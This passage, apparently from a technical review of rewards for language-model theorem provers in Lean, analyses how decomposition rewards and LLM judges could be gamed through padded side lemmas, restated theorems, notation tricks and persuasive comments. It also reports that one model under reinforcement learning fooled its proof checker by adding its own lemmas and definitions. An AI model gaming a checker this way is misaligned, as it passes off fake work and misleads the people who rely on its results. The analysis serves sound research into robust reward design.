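| Verina | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Clever | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| AlgoVeri | 32.6% | 52.8% |

The first column counts whole runs, while the second counts individual decomposition steps in runs that survived the counterexample search. A run proposes many lemmas, so nearly half of Verina's runs can be rejected even if few of the lemmas are false. Completed Verina proofs contain 17 lemmas on average. If a run proposes that many, a 3.6% chance of refuting each one is enough to reject 46% of runs.

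Some rejections are unavoidable, because a valid derivation of a false theorem needs at least one false lemma. The others show that it is worth both checking local correctness and searching for counterexamples. They provide no evidence about the operator count, which applies only to decompositions that have passed both checks.

### The gain from reinforcement learning

The most direct test of the reward compares the model before and after reinforcement learning under matched conditions. In a single training run, the gain was 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or two to six problems on a benchmark the size of Verina. A second run could easily give a different figure, so this is encouraging but weak evidence for the reward.

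Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operator count, because the model was also imitating successful proofs during this stage. The comparison could also understate the score's value. The developers had already used the score to choose the supervised training examples, keeping only decompositions that Lean accepted and that reduced the operator count, so the "before" model had also learned to write high-scoring decompositions. A clearer test would start two models from unfiltered examples, then train one with the score and the other with only the gate.

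The complete system proved 265 of 427 problems on the three benchmarks, or 62.0%, compared with 23.8% for the best competing prover, BFS-Prover-V2. Most of this 38-point lead must come from something other than the gain of one to three points.

Search accounts for much of Goedel-Code-Prover's lead. The competing systems had 128 attempts at each problem, and most of them wrote the whole proof each time. A single run of Goedel-Code-Prover can take up to 128 decomposition steps and then spend up to 128 rounds on each of up to 32 lemmas. That allows 4,096 rounds of proof writing, although a 30-minute limit per problem may end a run sooner. A round on one lemma is usually shorter than an attempt at a whole proof, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the computing budgets clearly weren't matched.

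*Goedel-Code-Prover* acknowledges that it compares complete systems with different inference methods. It also reports that competing open provers gained little from much larger compute budgets, so more compute alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But those provers used the extra compute to attempt more whole proofs, and the experiment didn't test them with the same two-stage search.

The supervised training also matters. The model learned from about 281,000 decomposition examples and 151,000 proof examples, which the developers generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. Reinforcement learning then ran for only 100 steps of 64 problems each, with eight decompositions per problem, or 51,200 in total.

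Another experiment on Verina swapped the models that performed the two stages:

| Model that splits the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | Problems proved |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.7% |

Splitting the theorem more than doubled the success rate even when the model that split it had no training on the score. Using the trained model instead of GPT-5.2-Pro to split the theorem added 3.8 points when Gemini wrote the proofs and 9.5 points when the trained model wrote them. The developers conclude that the model's splitting and proving skills adapted to each other. This is plausible, because the trained model had practised proving lemmas of the kind it proposes. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning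 both contributed to these gains, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Short statements that are hard to prove

Operator counts are a crude measure of difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem has fewer than 20 operators and would pass any random test, yet it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

A milder case appears in the developers' own finished proof. One lemma concludes that the number the program returns occurs once in the list. This conclusion has three operators (the program, the function that counts occurrences and the equals sign), and the lemma's proof relies on three other lemmas. One of those equates the length of a filtered list with a count of occurrences. It has four operators in its conclusion, but its proof is a short induction.

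When the score underestimates a lemma's difficulty, the model gets a high reward for proposing that lemma. The search then delays splitting it, because at each step it splits the open goal with the most operators.

The measure can also fail by giving a good decomposition no credit. In the earlier example about odd n, the conclusion "8 divides n² − 1" has three operators: "divides", the square and the minus sign. The actual proof uses the lemma n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), which has six. Because the lemma has more operators than the conclusion, the decomposition scores 0, the same as a restatement. The useful rewording "n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8" has three operators, so it also scores 0.

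This is less of a problem for programs, whose specifications tend to be long and contain several separate claims. A score that works on Verina could still be a poor reward for mathematics, where a short theorem often needs longer lemmas.

Dropping a hypothesis also reduces the count, although it makes the lemma a stronger claim. This can help, because a more general statement is sometimes easier to prove by induction. But it can also make the lemma false on rare inputs, and the counterexample search then has to find one of those inputs for the lemma to be rejected.

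The developers acknowledge that operator counting is a syntactic stand-in for proof difficulty. They suggest that semantic measures or learned predictions of difficulty might work better.

### Operators hidden in definitions

A definition can shorten a statement without changing its meaning. If the root theorem says "there is an integer m with n² − 1 = 8m", its conclusion has five operators. The lemma "8 divides n² − 1" means the same thing but has three. If only the conclusions are counted, the lemma scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, even though it changes only the notation.

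How easily a model can do this depends on how far the program unfolds definitions before counting. The developers' count of 18 seems to include operators from inside the definition of a valid input list, but it treats their filtering function as a single operator, even though that function has its own recursive definition. If a model may add definitions to the file, it could give the theorem's whole conclusion a new name and propose that name as a lemma. The lemma would then have a count of one and score 0.94. The developers' description of the counting tool doesn't give a rule for either case.

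*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent evidence from Quarry, a similar system for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq. A language model proposes several decompositions, and Quarry tries the one whose hardest lemma has the lowest estimated difficulty. The estimate uses 28 features, including the length of the goal and the numbers of hypotheses and logical connectives. Quarry learned the weight of each feature from records of which decompositions had led to proofs.

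Size was informative there too, with large positive weights on both the size of the goal and the size of its hypotheses. This supports the basic idea behind an operator count. But Zhang and colleagues warn that similar-looking statements can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how their definitions unfold. Quarry therefore moves the hypotheses out of the statement before measuring most features. It doesn't unfold definitions recursively, because that would be too slow, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it can miss difficulty hidden inside them.

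The paper's main example shows how counting operators can rank lemmas by difficulty in the wrong order. The theorem states that removing a certain kind of vertex from a graph leaves the maximum degree unchanged, where a vertex's degree is its number of neighbours. One lemma states that the maximum degree is at least the degree of any vertex. Another states that removing a vertex x doesn't change the degree of a different vertex v, provided x isn't a neighbour of v. The second lemma has more than twice as many operators, but Quarry rated the first as harder, at 0.51 compared with 0.38. The search supported this rating, since the first lemma needed two further lemmas about the largest element of a list, while the second needed only one.

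Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems on three benchmarks, beating the strongest competitor by 7 to 13 percentage points. Every system had ten minutes per theorem, so this comparison is fairer on computing time than the headline 62.0% result. However, Quarry uses its difficulty estimate only to choose what to try next, so a bad estimate wastes part of the ten minutes but doesn't train a model to produce more decompositions that trigger the same mistake.

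### Optimizing against the count

A measure that predicts difficulty in ordinary decompositions may stop predicting it once a model is trained to score well on the measure. At first, short lemmas tend to be easier because the model produces them by simplifying the problem. Later, it can shorten lemmas in other ways, such as using compact notation or dropping hypotheses, which don't necessarily make the proofs easier.

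The developers see using one score for both training and search as an advantage, because the model is trained to produce the decompositions that the search ranks highly. Sharing the score also removes a safeguard. If the model learns to write a kind of lemma whose difficulty the count underestimates, the search will rank those decompositions first instead of filtering them out. This would waste search effort but not produce a false result, because Lean still checks the final proof.

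After training, the scores rose on all three benchmarks, and many more decompositions scored above 0.5. Any successful training on this reward would raise the scores, even if it exploited the reward's flaws. A more informative test would measure how well the score predicts proofs before and after reinforcement learning, using several decompositions of each theorem. The developers' AUROC of 0.903 is not such a comparison. They cite the correlation as support for using the score as a reward, but a correlation measured at one point in training doesn't show that it will hold under further optimization.

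The released model's documentation, *Goedel-Code-Prover-8B*, includes a prompt instructing the model to make lemmas as small as possible, each ideally involving one basic function. The reward also encourages small lemmas, so a user who sees very short ones can't tell whether the reward or the prompt produced them.

The gain of 1.1 to 3.2 points suggests that any exploitation hadn't outweighed the benefits when training stopped. But the run of 51,200 decompositions was short compared with the one in which Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer drifted into long "or" statements. An operator count would discourage those long statements, so a comparable drift here would favor short lemmas that pass the random tests but are no easier to prove than the theorem.

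## Reports from large provers that decompose theorems

Developers of the largest provers have mostly not rewarded models for lemmas proved in failed attempts. Instead, they use lemmas to build training data, to search for proofs, or to train a separate model that writes sketches. Their systems were among the strongest of their time, but each combines many changes, and their reports rarely include a separate test of rewarding unfinished proofs.

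### Training data from solved sketches

Before training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues used two other models to build a set of examples. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, wrote a plan in ordinary language and a Lean sketch with `sorry` in place of the proof of each `have`. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove these subgoals one at a time, with the earlier ones as extra hypotheses.

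Ren and colleagues kept the theorems that the smaller prover had failed to prove directly but whose subgoals it had all proved. They excluded theorems with only some subgoals proved. For each theorem they kept, they combined the subgoal proofs into a complete proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. This produced hundreds of examples for fine-tuning the main model.

This selection rule removes most one-gap decompositions. Suppose the smaller prover has a 0.001 chance of proving a theorem directly on each attempt, and makes 32 attempts at the theorem and 32 at each lemma. A genuine split into three lemmas, each with a 0.1 chance per attempt, enters the data 87% of the time. A sketch whose only hard lemma restates the theorem enters 3% of the time, because the prover has to fail on the theorem and then prove the same statement in other words. When the theorem and the lemma get equal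 numbers of attempts, this chance is at most 25%, however hard the theorem is.

Restated hypotheses and side lemmas easily pass the same rule because the prover proves them immediately. But DeepSeek-V3 isn't trained on the outcome at this stage, so their success doesn't lead it to write more of them.

The subgoals also became training problems, both with and without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses, so a single sketch can provide an easy problem and a hard one. Suppose a sketch of the example theorem states the algebraic lemma and the lemma that k(k + 1) is even, then states "8 divides n² − 1" as its last `have`. Proving this last subgoal takes a line or two when the two lemmas are hypotheses, but without them it is the same problem as the root theorem.

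DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems in this way, nearly matching the 91.0% solved by the final 671-billion-parameter model. Decomposition was clearly a good way to find proofs, but it is harder to say whether training on the subgoals also produced a better prover, because Ren and colleagues didn't train a version without them. The final model proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts and 88.9% within 8,192, but only about 7% of PutnamBench.

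### A penalty for dropping planned lemmas

Early in training, Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out planned `have` lemmas, because the model's Lean proofs often departed from the plans in its reasoning. They call this penalty a consistency reward.

The penalty gives the model no reason to add lemmas outside the plan, but it can discourage the model from dropping useless ones that are already in it. Suppose the plan includes "n² is at least 0", but the proof doesn't need this fact. A correct proof that leaves the line out still incurs the penalty. In a group of 32 correct proofs where half keep the line, GRPO gives those proofs an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the penalty is.

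The model can also avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas, so the rule tends to shorten plans, which isn't necessarily good for hard theorems.

Ren and colleagues don't specify whether the penalty applies to failed proofs. If it does, a failed attempt gets partial credit for following its plan. In a group of 32 failures where only one attempt keeps all its planned lemmas, that attempt gets an advantage of 5.6, even if its plan was worthless. Such groups were probably uncommon, because the training set contained only theorems the model could already sometimes prove. Ending the penalty early also limited how far the model could adapt to it.

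Ren and colleagues report that the penalty improved accuracy, but they give no figures and no comparison with a run that lacked it. On miniF2F, the model proved 82.4% of the problems in its mode with written reasoning and 73.8% in its mode without. But the reasoning mode was also trained on the examples built from sketches and with reinforcement learning, and it wrote about nine times as much text per problem, so any of these could explain the difference.

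### Separate rewards for proofs and sketches

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, from ByteDance, trains one model to prove statements and another to write sketches. The prover sends lemmas to Lean one at a time and keeps each accepted lemma for later steps. It can also search Lean's library and run Python programs. It receives a reward of +1 if it completes the proof and −1 otherwise, so an attempt that proves ten useful lemmas and then runs out of space receives the same −1 as one that proves nothing.

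The developers didn't need partial credit here because successes weren't rare. They removed theorems that the starting model never proved, along with those it proved too often. About half of the attempts succeeded at the beginning of training, and nearly 90% did towards the end. Over the same period, the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and from about 15 tool calls to 10. The prover works lemma by lemma, but proving extra lemmas didn't increase its reward.

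The sketch model receives a theorem and a proof in ordinary language. It writes a list of lemmas, leaves each proof as a gap, and derives the theorem from the lemmas. The developers consider a sketch valuable if all its lemmas are true and the hardest is strictly easier than the theorem. In the earlier terms, the lemma least likely to be proved must still have a higher chance than the root theorem has of being proved directly, which rules out one-gap decompositions.

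The reward uses a language model's quality rating instead of measured probabilities. A sketch earns +1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and the model rates its quality at 0.7 or higher. Any other sketch earns −1.

A model that writes proofs in ordinary language also checks each lemma, and the sketch is rejected if the model judges any of them false. The developers found that this takes less compute than searching for a disproof with a formal prover. The model's instructions include Lean's conventions, which can make a lemma that is true in a textbook false in Lean. For example, in Lean 1/0 is 0, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and a divergent series has the sum 0.

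### The judge's rubric

An appendix to *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives the judge's instructions. The judge first looks for reasons to veto the sketch. A lemma can cause a veto if it is false, omits a hypothesis it needs, is trivial, repeats a hypothesis or restates the whole theorem.

Another reason for a veto is "proof by delegation" (the rubric's term). The sketch states some reasonable lemmas, then passes them to a wrapper lemma whose conclusion is the theorem itself and whose proof is left as a gap. For the example theorem, with n = 2k + 1, the wrapper could be "if k(k + 1) is even, then 8 divides n² − 1". The main proof looks organized, but the step from the lemmas to the theorem is missing.

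If the judge finds no reason for a veto, it gives the sketch two scores out of 10. One, a, measures how well the lemmas match a good plan, and the other, v, measures how useful they are for finding a proof. The final score is

$$(0.4\,a + 0.6\,v) \times \frac{\text{lemmas used in the main proof}}{\text{lemmas proposed}}.$$

The reward's threshold of 0.7 presumably corresponds to 7 on this scale. Lemmas as hard to prove as the theorem should get a v of at most 1, which limits the final score to 4.6.

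The developers print a sketch for a Putnam problem from 1999, which asks for a proof that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch has five lemmas:

- If p is zero, it has the required form.
- If p is not zero, then p = h²q, where the polynomial q is always positive.
- A polynomial that is always positive is a sum of two squares.
- If q is a sum of two squares, then so is h²q.
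- A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem requires.

Most of the mathematical difficulty is in the second and third lemmas. The other three are easy, so a reward for the fraction of lemmas proved would give the prover 0.6β for proving only those three.

The last lemma also has the same conclusion as the theorem and takes the result of the previous step as a hypothesis. It is easy to prove, and the main proof shows how the other lemmas fit together, so a judge that takes the proof's structure into account can accept it despite its resemblance to the forbidden wrapper. A program that only compared conclusions would reject it.

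### How a sketch could earn +1 without being better

Without a minimum number of lemmas, a sketch model could leave nearly all of the proof in one or two gaps. But some theorems need only two lemmas. The honest sketch of the example theorem gets −1 only because it has too few lemmas, and the model can avoid this penalty by adding a lemma that the proof doesn't need.

The table applies the published formula to made-up scores, assuming that Lean accepts every sketch, that the judge finds no reason for a veto, and that an added side lemma doesn't change a or v.

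| Sketch | a | v | Lemmas used | Score | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two excellent lemmas | 10 | 10 | 2 of 2 | 10.0 | −1 |
| The same, with an unused side lemma | 10 | 10 | 2 of 3 | 6.7 | −1 |
| The same, with the side lemma in a pointless step | 10 | 10 | 3 of 3 | 10.0 | +1 |
| Seven excellent lemmas and three unused ones | 10 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 7.0 | +1 |
| Three good lemmas and one as hard as the theorem, v averaged | 8 | 7 | 4 of 4 | 7.4 | +1 |
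| The same, with v set by the hardest lemma | 8 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 3.8 | −1 |

The factor for unused lemmas catches a side lemma in a small sketch but allows several in a large one. The model can avoid this factor altogether by mentioning the lemma in a step that does nothing, as in the earlier example of a padded proof. A judge may notice such a step, but the formula doesn't require it to. Very easy side lemmas are riskier for the model because of the veto on trivial lemmas. However, the rubric exempts useful facts with one-line proofs from the library, and "n² is at least 0" is roughly that kind of fact.

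The last two rows of the table matter more for one-gap decompositions. The developers' aim concerns the hardest lemma, but the judge gives one value score for all the lemmas together, and the prompt doesn't specify how to combine them. If the judge averages, three good lemmas can hide a gap as hard as the theorem. The judging prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) addresses this more directly, since one criterion is that no single step should look disproportionately difficult. That prompt applies to the informal plan, before the system writes a Lean sketch.

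The sketch model can also learn to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a particular kind of false lemma, the model can easily derive any theorem from such a lemma, and the sketch earns +1 every time. In ProD-RL, failed attempts to prove the lemma would gradually lower the value model's prediction. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes no similar correction for the judge. When the full system searches for a proof, the prover can disprove a lemma and send the sketch back for revision, but this doesn't affect the sketch reward.

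Comments are another possible weakness. The sketch for the polynomial problem contains a comment explaining why the model added a redundant hypothesis. If the judge reads such comments, the model could learn to describe weak lemmas persuasively. The developers don't report this or any other exploit. The binary reward limits the incentive, since a sketch that scores 7 gains nothing from further padding.

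### Results without an ablation

The complete system proved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems (87.9%), using up to ten days of computing per problem on one Nvidia H20 chip. It also proved 80% of a graduate-level problem set and 33% of a set at the level of doctoral exams, and solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. PutnamBench has since become too easy for the best provers. Five systems had reported proofs of all 672 problems in the current version by 30 September 2026, according to leaderboard data in *Numina Fuse* (2026).

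Without the sketch model, ByteDance's prover solved 359 of the 660 problems. The full system solved 221 more, but they can't all be due to better sketches, because the full system also had a model for informal proofs, much more compute, and the option of splitting an unproved lemma again. When a search reached its depth limit, the system restarted with the lemmas it had already proved. Lemmas from a failed search can therefore be useful as known facts even if they never earn a reward.

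The developers didn't test the sketch model before its reinforcement learning, and they didn't train one without the lemma minimum or with a different judge, so the scores provide almost no information about whether the sketch reward worked. The rubric is still useful evidence of which mistakes the developers thought worth guarding against.

### Faults that appear without a sketch reward

Some of these mistakes occur even without training a model on a decomposition reward. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines existing models without training them further. In its strongest version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the sketches, and an open model, Goedel-Prover-V2, tries to prove the subgoals. If both models fail on a subgoal, Gemini splits it again. The system solved 462 of the 660 PutnamBench problems (70.0%), so a pipeline can produce many useful sketches without a training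 stage for them.

Hilbert first checks that Lean accepts the sketch. Gemini then rewrites each subgoal as a separate theorem, and the system counts the `have` statements to make sure none is missing. Lean also checks that the root theorem follows from the rewritten subgoals. The prover then attempts each subgoal four times. A proof shows that the subgoal is true, so Gemini evaluates only the unproved ones. If Gemini judges a subgoal to be false or badly stated, it revises the sketch.

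Common faults at this last stage include missing hypotheses and unexpected behaviour of Lean's number types. For example, "n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)" is false if the separate theorem omits the condition n = 2k + 1. The statement "(a − b) + b = a" fails for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 and the left side becomes 3. Models make such mistakes even without an incentive, so a false lemma from a trained sketch model does not show that the reward encouraged it. However, a reward with a weak truth check could make false lemmas more common.

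Hilbert's checks do much less to prevent useless subgoals. The prompt for writing sketches forbids subgoals that repeat a hypothesis or are more complex than the original problem. But in the later check, Gemini judges only whether a subgoal is correct and provable, with instructions not to flag true facts that don't depend on the hypotheses. A side lemma or a restatement of a true theorem can therefore pass. Neither earns any reward, so they only waste compute.

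Varambally and colleagues don't count how often Gemini writes useless subgoals, but one of their published proofs contains a trivial one. The theorem is that if 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number for a positive integer n, then n = 42. Hilbert's proof has four subgoals:

- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- The number 42n divides 41n + 42.
- If 41n + 42 = k · 42n, then k = 1.
- If k satisfies this equation, and every number that satisfies it equals 1, then k = 1.

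The last subgoal just applies one hypothesis to another. The rubric in *Seed-Prover 1.5* would reject it as trivial, while a bonus for each proved lemma would give it full credit. It is harmless in Hilbert, and the finished proof uses it.

Long proofs aren't a reliable sign of reward hacking. Hilbert's PutnamBench proofs average 1,454 lines, and the longest has more than 15,000. Its prompt specifies subgoals that take one to three basic tactics each, which leads to many small lemmas. To find out whether a reward causes padding, a developer would have to compare the same model's sketches before and after training, using the same prompt.

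Hilbert's failures also suggest which models would benefit from a reward for sketches. In a PutnamBench run with one try per problem, 45% of the failures with Gemini as the planner occurred while proving a subgoal, and 27% while writing a sketch. With a weaker planner, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 87% occurred while writing a sketch. A reward for any sketch that Lean accepts could teach the weaker model to write such sketches. The stronger model more often needs easier subgoals or a better prover, and this reward would not help with either.

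### A reward for valid structure alone

A simpler approach accepts any sketch with a valid structure. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with 560 billion parameters that can write both complete proofs and sketches. If a direct proof fails, the model writes a sketch, which enters the training data if Lean accepts it with its gaps and the theorem statement is unchanged. The model also practices writing sketches during reinforcement learning, apparently with the same test.

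The test doesn't measure how hard or useful the lemmas are, so a one-gap decomposition passes. But it doesn't encourage padding, because every extra lemma could contain an error. If each lemma has a 10% chance of containing one, a sketch with five lemmas passes 59% of the time and a sketch with one passes 90% of the time. The developers also favored shorter outputs and fewer tool calls when selecting examples for supervised training. Both choices could push the model towards fewer and larger gaps, a tendency that ByteDance's minimum of three lemmas counteracts.

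The results suggest that this didn't go very far. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each mode, with a limit of 32 attempts:

| Mode | miniF2F test | ProofNet test | PutnamBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole proof, no feedback from Lean | 84.4 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Whole proof, with feedback | 90.2 | 36.1 | 10.4 |
| Sketch first, with feedback | 93.9 | 47.3 | 28.9 |

Writing a sketch first nearly tripled the number of PutnamBench problems solved with feedback, which suggests that most sketches did not leave a single gap as hard as the theorem. Splitting difficult lemmas further raised the score from 31.7% to 41.5% at a larger budget.

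One possible reason is that the model had already learned to write useful sketches from supervised examples, and the reward did little to discourage this. The developers also dropped problems from data generation once every attempt had passed in two consecutive rounds, which would remove any theorem where the model had found a sketch that always passes. They don't compare sketches from before and after reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear whether the training improved them.

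They did make this kind of comparison for another fault, after the model learned to cheat on complete proofs. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of accepted proofs suddenly rose. The checker confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything else. The model had learned to fool the checker by adding its own lemmas and definitions.

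The developers wrote a stricter checker that examines the structure of the whole file, then restarted training from step 80. They compared the two runs on 1,024 training problems:

| Check | Old checker, step 100 | Stricter checker, step 96 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also intact | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

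By step 100 of training with the old checker, 71% of the proofs that passed it were fake. The model trained this way also produced far fewer genuine proofs than the model from the repaired run. Even in the repaired run, 29% of the proofs that passed the old checker failed the stricter one.

This exploit involved a reward for complete proofs, so avoiding partial credit doesn't remove the need for a strict checker. It took hold within a few dozen steps, much faster than the drift towards long "or" statements in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues. Fake proofs are easier to count than bad lemmas, because a program can identify them once the developers know what to look for. Neither Meituan nor ByteDance gives a similar count of restatements, side lemmas or one-gap decompositions during training, so their reports don't show whether these became more common as the benchmark scores rose.
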